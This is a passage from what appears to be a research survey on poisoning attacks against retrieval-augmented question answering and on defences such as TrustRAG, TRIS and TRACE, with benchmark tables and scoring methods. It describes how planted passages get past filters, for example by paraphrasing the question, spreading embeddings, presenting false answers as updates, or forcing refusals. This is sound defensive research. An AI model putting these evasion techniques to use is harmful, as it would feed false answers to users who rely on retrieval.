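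A third trace is the question itself, which many attacks copy into the planted passage. Jung and colleagues removed any passage containing text very similar to the question. With three open models, this kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and an attack based on planted instructions below 12%, and it had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. Their own attack, CamoDocs, does not copy the question. It succeeded against the same filter on 75% to 78% of HotpotQA questions and about 40% of those from Natural Questions.

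### Clustering near-duplicates

TrustRAG looks for planted passages that resemble one another. An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually generates them all from that question and the same false answer, so their vectors lie close together. TrustRAG splits the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres and then moves each centre to the average of its group. It removes a tightly packed group if its passages also share many words in the same order. Without this second condition, the filter could discard genuine passages that fell into the same group as a single planted one.

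A second stage deals with any false passages that remain. The model writes down what it knows about the question, sorts this text and the retrieved passages into consistent groups, and discards conflicting or irrelevant passages. It then answers from either its own knowledge or the passages, whichever it judges more reliable.

The table shows results against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. The middle columns give the attack success rate.

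| Planted passages out of five | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages | Accuracy with both stages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

Clustering stopped most attacks that planted two or more passages, but attacks that planted only one still succeeded 50% of the time, because a single passage has no near-duplicates to cluster with. The second stage provided most of the defense against single-passage attacks.

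The last column shows how much TrustRAG depends on parametric knowledge. When all five passages were false, the system answered 83% of the questions correctly. Llama answered 70% correctly with no passages at all, so most of these answers probably came from parametric knowledge. The defence's prompts may have elicited more of that knowledge than the question alone did.

When there was no attack, TrustRAG also raised accuracy from 71% to 82%, but Jung and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on NeoQA, a dataset of questions about fictional events that no model could have learned. Still without an attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved NeoQA documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% that the model scored without retrieval. Changing the clustering threshold never raised accuracy above 12.6%. On HotpotQA, where the model knew many of the answers, TrustRAG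 removed only 13% of the documents and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%.

Zhou and colleagues had tested their defence against more varied attacks. In one test they removed the question from the planted passages, and in another they varied the passages' reasoning and style. With Mistral-Nemo-12B as the reader, the attacks' success rates on Natural Questions stayed between 1% and 14%. CamoDocs spreads out the passages' vectors, but neither of these changes was designed specifically to do that. In Jung and colleagues' HotpotQA test with Llama-3.1-8B, spreading out the vectors raised the attack's success rate against TrustRAG from 11.5% to 28.7%. The full attack's success rate on Natural Questions was only 9%, so TrustRAG still offered some protection. On HotpotQA, the success rate was 24% with GPT-5.4-mini as the reader and 8% with Claude-Haiku-4.5.

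A single passage can get past clustering without any such effort. For each question, CorruptRAG plants one passage that presents the correct answer as outdated. This attack succeeded against TrustRAG on 30% of HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The rate fell to 8% when Jung and colleagues planted ten such passages per question, because the passages formed a cluster.

### Combining several filters

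TRIS, the defence that Bin Munir and colleagues developed, applies three checks in sequence, each of which looks for a different trace:

1. A second embedding model, unrelated to the retriever, computes new vectors for the retrieved passages. K-means sorts them into three clusters, and TRIS keeps only the largest. Planted passages are supposed to fall outside it because the attacker wrote them to suit the retriever.
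2. A word-matching test compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and removes passages that repeat most of the question.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, then judges each passage separately. It removes a passage only if the passage clearly contradicts its answer and gives no evidence of a genuine update.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded on Natural Questions with five planted passages among the 50 retrieved. The attacker either repeated the question or used the retriever's parameters to optimise the wording.

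| Checks in use | Question repeated | Wording optimised |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Word matching | 4% | about 71% |
| Comparison with memory | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and word matching | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and comparison with memory | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Word matching stopped nearly all the attacks that repeated the question but almost none of the others. Using all three checks worked less well against the attacks that repeated the question than using only clustering and word matching. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the third check, which sometimes removed genuine passages because their wording differed from the model's own answer.

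They also had the attacker paraphrase the question instead of repeating it. The planted passages ranked almost as highly as before, with 4.97 of the five still in the top 50, but the word-matching test removed almost none of them. With clustering and word matching together, the attack's success rate was 32%. Adding the comparison with memory cut this to 15%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. They did not test an attacker who knows which second embedding model TRIS uses.

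Even the explanation for the clustering step is doubtful, since replacing the second embedding model with the retriever's own barely changed the attack success rate, from 32% to 33%. The step also needs enough passages to form meaningful groups. With only five retrieved passages, attacks still succeeded against TRIS 85% to 93% of the time.

TRIS may also reduce accuracy on questions that need several facts, such as those in HotpotQA. Under attack, the recommended version answered 74% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 76% for an undefended system with no attack. On HotpotQA, the figures were 58% and 74%. These gaps combine the harm from the attack with any harm from the filter.

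The experiments provide little evidence of how well TRIS defends against a single strong passage, because one PoisonedRAG passage among 50 never changed the undefended system's answer.

### Tracing an answer to its tokens

A filter can also look for the words that push a model towards an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced TRACE in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. For each token in a passage, TRACE calculates how strongly a small change to the token's vector would alter the probability that the model begins its reply with a stock phrase, such as "Yes, the answer is:".

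$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\right\rVert_2$$

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each of those phrases in place of the stock phrase. It raises an alert if the same influential tokens again recur across passages. The calculation needs access to the model's parameters, so an operator who can only send text to a commercial model could not run it on that model.

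The researchers tested TRACE on six open models. For each question, they planted five PoisonedRAG passages and the system retrieved five passages. In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks with nearly all the models. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, it also identified part of the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of cases. With Llama-3.1-8B, it took just over a second per question.

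TRACE treats agreement between passages as a sign of attack, whereas the voting defences treat it as a sign that the answer is reliable. Genuine passages also agree, so a balanced setting raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary questions, and on 39% of the 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. In a comparison with three of the models, this setting detected 88% of attacks. With that detection rate and the 13% false-alarm rate, only about 6% of alerts would be correct if one question in 100 were under attack.

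TRACE would usually miss a single planted passage. Its balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in four passages at the first step and in three at the second. A false name that appears in only one passage can't meet either condition, however strongly it influences the answer.

Xu and colleagues see a wider mismatch between attacks and filters. Many filters rely on planted text looking abnormal or being easy to separate from the rest, but newer attacks produce fluent passages that fit the collection. They recommend checking where a document came from and how it affects answers across many questions. Of the 56 defence papers they examined, only four deal mainly with the collection itself, for example by recording the origin of each document.

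### Training the reader to recognise altered passages

Longpre and colleagues trained their reader to follow altered passages so that its answers would stay current when facts changed. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, instead trained theirs to resist altered passages. They added a small classifier, called a discriminator, to a Fusion-in-Decoder reader. The discriminator takes each encoded passage and predicts whether someone has altered the text.

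The reader and the discriminator train together with three penalties. The first is for wrong answers, the second is for misclassified passages, and the third pushes altered passages to score higher than original ones for the same question. The discriminator shares an encoder with the part of the reader that writes the answer, so the encoded passages come to include signs of tampering that the reader can use.

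For the test, Hong and colleagues replaced the correct answers in some of the retrieved passages with random names of the same type. They also put the discriminator's predictions in GPT-3.5's prompt. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions with five passages.

| Share of passages altered | Fusion-in-Decoder | With discriminator | GPT-3.5 | With discriminator's predictions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
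| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

The discriminator barely lowered scores on unaltered passages, but it recovered only a small part of the loss caused by altered ones. When a quarter of the passages were altered, about 96% of those it flagged were in fact altered, but it missed roughly a third of the altered ones. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8 without any passages, which is higher than its score with retrieval and the discriminator when 35% of passages were altered.

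Hong and colleagues examined a sample of altered passages and found that 27.5% contained a name that no longer fitted its surroundings, which could reveal the edit. They therefore trained another discriminator on passages rewritten by GPT-3.5 and tested it on passages rewritten by GPT-4. With 35% of passages altered, the Fusion-in-Decoder reader gained only 1.6 points on a sample of Natural Questions, compared with 10.2 points for random names. On TriviaQA, it gained 12.2 points. The discriminator recognised the rewritten Natural Questions passages about as well as those with random names, so identifying a false passage did not ensure that the reader ignored it.

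The passages in these tests were not designed to fool the discriminator, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who could test passages on a copy of it. Hong and colleagues found that training on both random names and rewritten passages was necessary to handle both, which suggests that an attacker could benefit from a kind of edit not used in training.

Asking a general language model to find false passages worked much worse than training a discriminator. In the test with a quarter of the passages altered, GPT-3.5 was right about only 32% of the passages it flagged. Newer attacks also get past models that haven't been trained to detect false passages. In Jung and colleagues' 2026 tests, a separate language model screened the passages before GPT-5.4-mini read them, but PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 63% of HotpotQA questions and CorruptRAG on 75%. The screening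 model was better at rejecting passages that contained explicit instructions.

Other researchers train readers on noisy passages without requiring the reader to label each one. RetRobust, by Yoran and colleagues (2023), trains a model on automatically generated examples to cope with passages that lack the answer. This should help against distractors, but a planted passage appears to answer the question, and a reader trained only to ignore irrelevant text has not learned to reject it. Xu and colleagues list later methods, such as RbFT, that also train on misleading or counterfactual passages.

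### Showing the model examples

A reader can learn from examples in its prompt without training. In *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) built these examples from short SQuAD passages, each with a question and its answer. To some examples, they added a second passage that contradicted the first and made "conflict" the expected answer. For each new question, the system chose the examples whose questions were most similar.

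They then inserted one conflicting passage among five retrieved passages and measured how often each model replied "conflict". The table shows results on Natural Questions with no examples and with five examples, two of which contained a conflict.

| Model | Conflicts reported, no examples | Conflicts reported, five examples | Accuracy without a conflict, no examples | Accuracy without a conflict, five examples |
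|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 10.7% | 35.2% | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen1.5 (72B) | 8.8% | 24.2% | 76.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 31.6% | 55.5% | 56.9% |

The examples helped Llama considerably, but it still missed about two thirds of the conflicts. Qwen lost 2.7 points on questions without a conflict. One language model wrote the conflicting passages for the examples and another wrote those for the test, so the tested models could not succeed merely by recognising one model's style. Unlike CorruptRAG's passages, however, these contained no text meant to explain the conflict away.

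A correct reply in this test is the word "conflict" rather than an answer to the question, so the user of such a system would avoid the falsehood but still wouldn't learn the answer.

### Checking passages against the model's knowledge

Astute RAG (2024) has the model write passages from memory and then reconciles them with the retrieved ones. Zhou and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. When one of five passages was planted, the attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 73% without a defence. When all five were planted, it succeeded 29% of the time. Accuracy without an attack rose from 71% to 75%.

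Astute RAG did worse when the context was right and the model's memory was less useful. Pham Van and Tran tested it on questions with Wikidata facts, scoring it by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. When the facts were correct, Astute RAG scored 40 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while methods that mostly follow the context scored 64 to 72. When the facts were false, Astute RAG scored −8 and the other methods scored between −57 and −74.

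AdaCAD takes the opposite approach to Astute RAG. The more the context disagrees with the model's memory, the further AdaCAD pushes the answer towards the context. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 55.7 to 66.8 when the context contained correct facts, but when the facts were false, it raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 70% on questions that Llama could answer from memory.

Pham Van and Tran argue that any fixed rule has this weakness. If a share π of contexts is correct, a rule's average score is

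$$S(\pi)=\pi S(1)+(1-\pi)S(0)$$

where S(1) is its score with correct contexts and S(0) its score with false ones. A method that scores 70 and −60 would average 57 if 90% of contexts were correct, but only 5 if half were. A system that changes its behaviour with π can do better than one that follows the same rule everywhere.

Their own method lets the operator set π. The model first writes notes from its own knowledge, once normally and five times with random variation. A fact that appears in all six runs is more likely to be real knowledge than a guess. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The reader then states both the information in the context and the model's own knowledge, and a selector estimates the probability P that each possible answer is correct.

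The selector was trained with π₀ = 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the contexts were correct. For an answer taken from the context, it adjusts P to the operator's value of π:

$$\log\frac{P'}{1-P'}=\log\frac{P}{1-P}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

Suppose the selector gives "Boston" a probability of 0.6, but the operator believes only 10% of contexts are correct. The adjusted probability is 0.33. The system gives its most probable answer only if its probability exceeds 0.5, so it would not answer "Boston".

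When the facts were false, the notes raised Qwen's accuracy from 8.2% to 67.0% and Llama's from 12.0% to 32.2% on questions that the models could answer from memory. With π set to the true share of correct contexts, the full system was never significantly worse than the best fixed method, even when nearly all contexts were correct. But an operator rarely knows that share, and an attacker can lower it for a chosen subject.

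Pham Van and Tran then tested the frozen system on ClashEval, where 89% of the 10,942 records had an altered document. They kept π at 0.25, although only 11% of the documents were correct. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, beating an ordinary reader by 11.1 points and two other methods for handling conflicts by 12.2 and 25.6 points. The negative score means it still gave more wrong answers than correct ones. With Qwen, it beat ten of eleven other methods and tied with the eleventh, Astute RAG.

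GenRead, a method that ignores the document, did better with Llama, scoring −9.5. It gave no answer to 62% of the questions, which helped its score because most documents were false. On unaltered documents, it scored 53.9 points below Pham Van and Tran's system. The ClashEval documents were not written to defeat their system, so the test does not cover an attacker who has adapted to it.

### When the model does not know, or the facts have changed

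A model can't use its parametric knowledge to detect a false passage if it doesn't know the fact. Pham Van and Tran tested their system on legal questions about housing, which the model answered incorrectly 60% of the time on its own. With Qwen, their system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reader. TrustRAG lost accuracy on NeoQA for the same reason.

TRIS keeps any passage that its model cannot judge. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this with ten questions about events after the model's training. The comparison with the model's memory removed none of the 50 genuine passages, while the other two checks, word matching and clustering, removed all 30 planted ones. Keeping uncertain passages avoids the damage seen on NeoQA, but the comparison then gives no protection. An attacker who paraphrased the question would also get past word matching, and only clustering would remain.

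A fact that changed after the model's training is harder to handle than one the model never learned. If a company has since appointed a new chief executive, the model may confidently name the old one and reject a true passage about the successor. A planted passage naming someone else contradicts the model's memory in the same way, so the contradiction alone doesn't show which passage is false.

TRIS makes an exception for passages that give evidence of a genuine update, and keeps them. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG exploit that kind of exception by presenting the false answer as an update. A system would need evidence from outside the passage, such as a trusted source or the document's history, to tell a real update from an invented one.

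### Declining to answer

A system that cannot tell which side is right can decline to answer. Pham Van and Tran's threshold of one half follows from treating a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a correct one is good. If a wrong answer instead costs c times as much as a correct one is worth, and declining costs nothing, the system should answer only when its probability q of being correct satisfies

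$$q>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

An operator who considers an error four times as harmful would therefore set the threshold at 0.8. In Pham Van and Tran's tests, declining to answer below a threshold of one half always beat answering every question, by 3.0 to 5.9 points on the Wikidata questions and by 1.3 to 34.6 points on ClashEval.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which are hard to get for unfamiliar kinds of conflict, as Chen, Zhang and Choi found with their calibrator. On ClashEval with Llama, the selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were correct only 18% of the time.

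Abstention also gives an attacker a way to suppress correct answers, and a higher confidence threshold for answering makes this easier. Suppose a system is 85% confident that Obama was born in Honolulu, and one planted passage lowers this to 60%. The system still answers correctly if its threshold is 50%, but with a threshold of 80% it gives no answer, even though the attacker never made the false birthplace convincing.

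If a defence withholds an answer whenever it detects a conflict or an attack, an attacker can block answers by planting passages meant to be detected. A system that declined to answer whenever TRACE raised an alert would have this weakness. Several of the attacks that Xu and colleagues survey already aim to cause refusals.

The attack success rate does not measure this damage when it includes only the attacker's chosen answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model could avoid attacks by refusing every question, so they also require a minimum accuracy. Pham Van and Tran report correct, wrong and missing answers separately. For the false Wikidata facts that Llama could have corrected from memory, their system answered wrongly only 16.5% of the time but gave no answer in about half the cases.

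A less drastic fallback is to show the user both answers and where each came from. Pham Van and Tran's reader already produces this information before the selector reduces it to one answer or none. In the Obama example, the user would see "Honolulu" alongside "Boston" and could check the sources. This only helps if the correct answer is stored in the model's parameters or appears in a retrieved passage.

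## How should robustness be measured?

Any measure of robustness depends on what the system should have answered, and researchers disagree about that. Suppose someone replaces "Honolulu" with "Boston" in a passage about Obama's birthplace. A reader model that answers "Boston" passes Longpre and colleagues' test, because facts can change and the model should answer from the passage it is given. The same answer fails Hong and colleagues' test, because the passage is false.

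The same problem occurs with unedited passages. Park and Lee give the example of a question about how many countries belong to OPEC. One retrieved passage gave 14 members as of May 2017, and another gave 15 as of June 2018. The model answered 15, but the dataset's accepted answer was 14.

Instructions can also change the expected answer. In Park and Lee's conflict test, a model failed if it kept its true answer instead of replying "conflict". In their test where the expected reply was "unanswerable", Mistral gave the true answer to 10.5% of the TriviaQA questions, presumably from parametric knowledge, and got no credit.

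### Four scores from the same answers

The table shows invented results for 1,000 questions that a system answers before and after an attack.

| Before the attack | Right after | Attacker's answer after | Another wrong answer after | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 560 | 100 | 40 | 700 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 580 | 130 | 290 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. The RAD score, which covers only the questions answered correctly before the attack, is 560/700, or 80%. The attack success rate is 13% over all questions and 14.3% (100/700) over those answered correctly before the attack. All of these figures are accurate, but readers could get a different impression of how much harm the attack did depending on which one a paper reports.

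Accuracy and RAD are related by

$$A_{\text{after}}=A_{\text{before}}\cdot\text{RAD}+(1-A_{\text{before}})\cdot g$$

where g is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, here 20/300. The system lost 140 correct answers, but accuracy fell by only 120 because it gained 20 others. RAD counts all 140 losses, but it can flatter a weak system. One that started with 300 correct answers and kept 270 would have a RAD score of 90%, although it answered far fewer questions correctly than the system in the table.

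The attack success rate and the memorisation ratio both leave out the 40 correct answers that changed to some other wrong answer. For the questions first answered correctly, the memorisation ratio would be 560/660, or 85%. A study that gives the whole table lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

### Which questions count

In the invented table, the system gives the attacker's answer to 30 questions that it had answered wrongly before the attack. Some of those earlier wrong answers may already have matched the attacker's, and an overall success rate would count them as successes for the attack too.

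In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) counted the responses that contained the attacker's answer before and after an attack. They used PoisonedRAG passages for 100 questions per dataset, with Llama-3-8B as the reader and k = 5. On HotpotQA, 17 responses contained the attacker's answer before any attack. With one planted passage, 60 did, but only 46 of those were new. On Natural Questions, 62 of 64 were new, so excluding responses that already contained the attacker's answer matters much more on HotpotQA.

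They also reran the reader without the planted passages, and the attacker's answer disappeared in 45 of the 46 new HotpotQA cases. With five planted passages, 96 responses contained the attacker's answer, and in every case at least one planted passage was enough to produce it without the others. The extra passages may therefore have helped the attack mainly by displacing genuine ones.

Some measures of defences count only the attacks that worked without the defence. *InceptionRAG* (2026) calculates its bypass rate this way, as the share of those attacks that still succeed once the defence is on. The rate can't detect a defence that causes new failures. Dahal and Xiong looked for such failures by running the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. The net benefit is then

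$$\text{net reduction}=\text{attacker's answers prevented}-\text{attacker's answers introduced}$$

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60. The bypass rate would be 40/60, or 67%, which suggests that the defence stopped a third of the attacks. With no attack, the defence added 12 responses that contained the attacker's answer.

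### Naming an answer or giving it

Those totals depend on how a study decides whether a response gives the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong first used substring matching, which checks only whether that answer appears anywhere in the response. They then read the 20 responses in which TrustRAG had introduced the attacker's answer and found that 6 endorsed it, while the other 14 mentioned it but questioned or rejected the planted passage. Of the 20 responses that TrustRAG appeared to have corrected, it had actually corrected 16.

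GPT-4o-mini then classified each response by whether it endorsed the attacker's answer. On HotpotQA, it found 35 endorsements without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG, although substring matching had given 60 for both. On Natural Questions, the two scoring methods ranked the defences differently. Substring matching gave TrustRAG 46 and an adapted RobustRAG 42, where lower is better, but GPT-4o-mini gave them 7 and 20. A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements on HotpotQA from 35 to 61.

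In a check of 95 responses against human labels, the judge gave a definite verdict on 69 and matched the human label on 64 of those. It was much worse at deciding whether an answer was correct, giving no definite verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's responses to 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack. TrustRAG may therefore have avoided some false answers by giving vague ones.

*GuardRAG* uses substring matching for both accuracy and attack success. The response "He was born in Honolulu, not Boston" would count as both correct and a successful attack. Exact match would count it as neither.

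Exact match partly measures whether a model answers briefly. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that adding one worked example to the prompt raised the exact match score of Phi-3-mini, a small language model, from 32.7 to 47.6. Its F1 score, which allows partial credit, rose less, from 55.0 to 63.5, so some of the exact match gain probably came from the format of the answers.

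Lists of accepted aliases reduce this problem, but they need to cover both the correct answer and the attacker's answer. *InceptionRAG* adds paraphrases of the attacker's answer to its list, which catches successful attacks that a single spelling would miss. A study that did this only for the attacker's answer would make its attack look stronger relative to the system's accuracy.

Papers also define "attack success rate" differently. *RAGuard* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a false document outranks the correct one and also misleads the reader. A rate of zero under this definition does not show that a system is robust. In one of the paper's tests on Natural Questions, BM25 had a rate of zero but put the correct document in the top five for only 7% of questions.

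### Where the false text goes and who wrote it

A study that inserts a passage after retrieval must choose where to place it. *RADAR* (2026) reports results for different positions among up to 50 passages. When the task was to write biographies and the last of 50 passages contained an attacker's instructions, an undefended system's factual accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 80.6% for a system using the RADAR defence. Inserting passages after retrieval tests the reader but not the retriever.

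The same defence can look excellent or useless depending on how many passages are planted relative to k. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that flag unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores. On HotpotQA with k = 5, the detectors caught 59 of 60 responses containing the attacker's answer with one planted passage, but none of 96 with five. This is probably because a single planted passage scores far above the genuine ones, whereas five planted passages have similar scores. TrustRAG's clustering, by contrast, works better against several planted passages than against one.

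Results also depend on how the attacker writes the false text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave the accepted answer to 81.6% of health questions without documents, 93.9% with helpful documents, and 0.4% with documents written specifically to deceive. Under weaker forms of adversarial rewriting, open models often scored between 55% and 70%.

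Testing a defence against a fixed attack overestimates how well it would perform against an attacker who has studied it. TRIS, for instance, became much less effective when the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it.

### A benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran existing attacks and defences under the same rules in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a particular false answer. Three try to make it decline chosen questions, and three try to make it decline any question containing a trigger phrase.

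For each type of attack, the researchers chose 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. They left out any question to which the system already gave the attacker's answer. GPT-4o-mini was the reader, with k = 5, and also judged the answers.

The table shows results on Natural Questions. The refusal attack inserts an instruction to decline to answer the question. Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before the search. InstructRAG prompts the model to explain how the passages support its answer and to use its own knowledge if they don't help.

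| Defence | PoisonedRAG, success | PoisonedRAG, accuracy | CorruptRAG (rewritten), success | CorruptRAG (rewritten), accuracy | Refusal attack, success | Refusal attack, accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% | 85% | 15% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% | 88% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% | 85% | 15% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% | 85% | 15% |
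| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% | 7% | 79% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% | 8% | 78% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% | 53% | 42% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% | 1% | 75% |

InstructRAG and Astute RAG largely stopped the refusal attack but did much less against false answers. RobustRAG reduced both kinds of attack, though the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because it relies on most passages being genuine, and planted passages filled almost the entire top five.

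TrustRAG resisted the attacks best but lowered accuracy. With no attack, the undefended system correctly answered 82% of the questions used for the false-answer attacks. Across the datasets, TrustRAG's accuracy was often more than 20% below the undefended system's no-attack accuracy. The researchers found that TrustRAG's first stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when all of them were genuine. None of the 13 attacks is designed to get past a particular defence, so the low attack success rates against TrustRAG are not worst-case figures.

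The strength of the attacks also depended on the test budget. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write PoisonedRAG's passages, the attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions. When they used GPT-4.1 with the same reader, it succeeded on 84%. They estimated that attacking this dataset would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1. They chose the cheaper model because they had 15 datasets to cover, but an attacker interested in one question would pay only about a dollar to use GPT-4.1.

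Attack success also depended on how the retriever compared vectors. On Natural Questions, Phantom, a trigger-phrase attack, succeeded 97% of the time when the retriever used the dot product, but never when it used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

### What the expanded datasets changed

Zhang and colleagues also made two expanded versions of each dataset, one with 5 added texts supporting the correct answer to each test question and one with 30. The table gives attack success rates.

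| Attack | Natural Questions, original | With 5 added | With 30 added | MS MARCO, original | With 5 added | With 30 added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed form | 89% | 14% | 0% | 76% | 7% | 2% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The researchers conclude that adding relevant content can protect a system without any other defence. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts, and each one began with the test question, a trick that PoisonedRAG also uses to make its passages rank highly. An operator could do this only if they knew both the question and its answer in advance. Ordinary passages that repeat a fact would match the question less closely, so they would probably protect the system less.

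Part of the drop came from retrieval, since the new texts pushed out planted ones. With five texts added on Natural Questions, an average of about 2.4 PoisonedRAG passages still reached the top five, compared with 2.0 of CorruptRAG's rewritten passages. CorruptRAG still succeeded far more often, so its advantage came from its effect on the reader. The same lead researcher worked on CorruptRAG and the benchmark, so the comparison is worth repeating independently.

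Increasing k had little effect on most attacks in the original Natural Questions collection, because the additional passages rarely contained the answer. In the version with five added texts, both forms of CorruptRAG became more effective as k rose. The effect of k therefore depends on how much correct evidence the collection contains.

The researchers also tested systems that do not always search. One of them, FLARE, answers from memory first and retrieves passages only if the model's confidence is low. Planted passages had much less effect on it, but partly because it often didn't retrieve any, so its low attack success rate doesn't show that its reader can recognise a false passage.

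### RAGStress and different kinds of error

Poisoning benchmarks usually treat a collection as either clean or attacked. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) instead varied the type and severity of the errors. It started from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Haiku turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article that gave the answer, then wrote 12 damaged versions of each, covering four types of error at three severities.

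- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
- Contradiction asserts a wrong answer.
- Numeric typos change a figure but keep the correct answer's label.
- Relevance poisoning replaces the content with filler on the same topic.

The researchers tested five systems on 700 questions under 15 conditions, for 52,500 answers. All the articles were in one index, and a filter determined which versions each search could return. Each answer was a letter from A to D, so scoring did not need aliases or a judge. The table shows accuracy for each type of error, averaged over the three severities.

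| Documents available | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Numeric typos | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
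| Relevance poisoning | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The systems were almost equally accurate with clean documents, but up to 47 points apart with factual corruption, where Llama was close to the 25% it would get by guessing. Accuracy without documents did not predict resistance to false ones. Without documents, Qwen answered more questions correctly than Opus, but it did far worse with factual corruption. Qwen also scored highest with clean documents, so it may follow its documents more closely. A test that rewarded following the text, as Longpre and colleagues' did, might well rank Qwen above Opus.

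In Yang and colleagues' tests of relevance poisoning, Llama answered 42.3% of questions correctly with no documents and 94.0% with the supposedly uninformative ones, so most of those documents must still have revealed the answer. This may be why the poisoning did little harm, though Yang and colleagues argue that models can easily discard off-topic content. This part of the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how models cope with distractors.

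The mixed condition has a similar problem. About 79% of the retrieved documents were damaged, but many had only a numeric typo or filler and could still support the correct answer. Yang and colleagues rightly warn against treating the mixed score as a worst case.

Severity had less effect than the type of error. Each system's scores for factual corruption differed by at most 3 points across the three severity levels. Moderate contradictions lowered scores more than obvious ones for four of the five systems. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions, 55.7% with subtle ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. But no person checked the severity labels, and one model wrote all the errors, so the pattern may come from how that model interpreted "moderate".

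### Artificial and natural conflicts

Attackers and researchers create the conflicts in most of these tests, but ordinary searches also return conflicting passages. To study these natural conflicts, Liu and colleagues built a dataset called QACC from 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous. They collected up to ten Google results for each question and asked annotators whether the results supported different answers. About 25% of the questions had conflicting results.

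Questions with conflicting answers had an average of 2.47 different answers. At least half of the results supported one answer for only 29% of these questions. Defences that look for a majority would therefore often find none, even without an attacker.

The table shows exact match scores for models given one worked example.

| Model | Results conflict | Results agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 54.1 |
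| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 42.5 | 52.0 |

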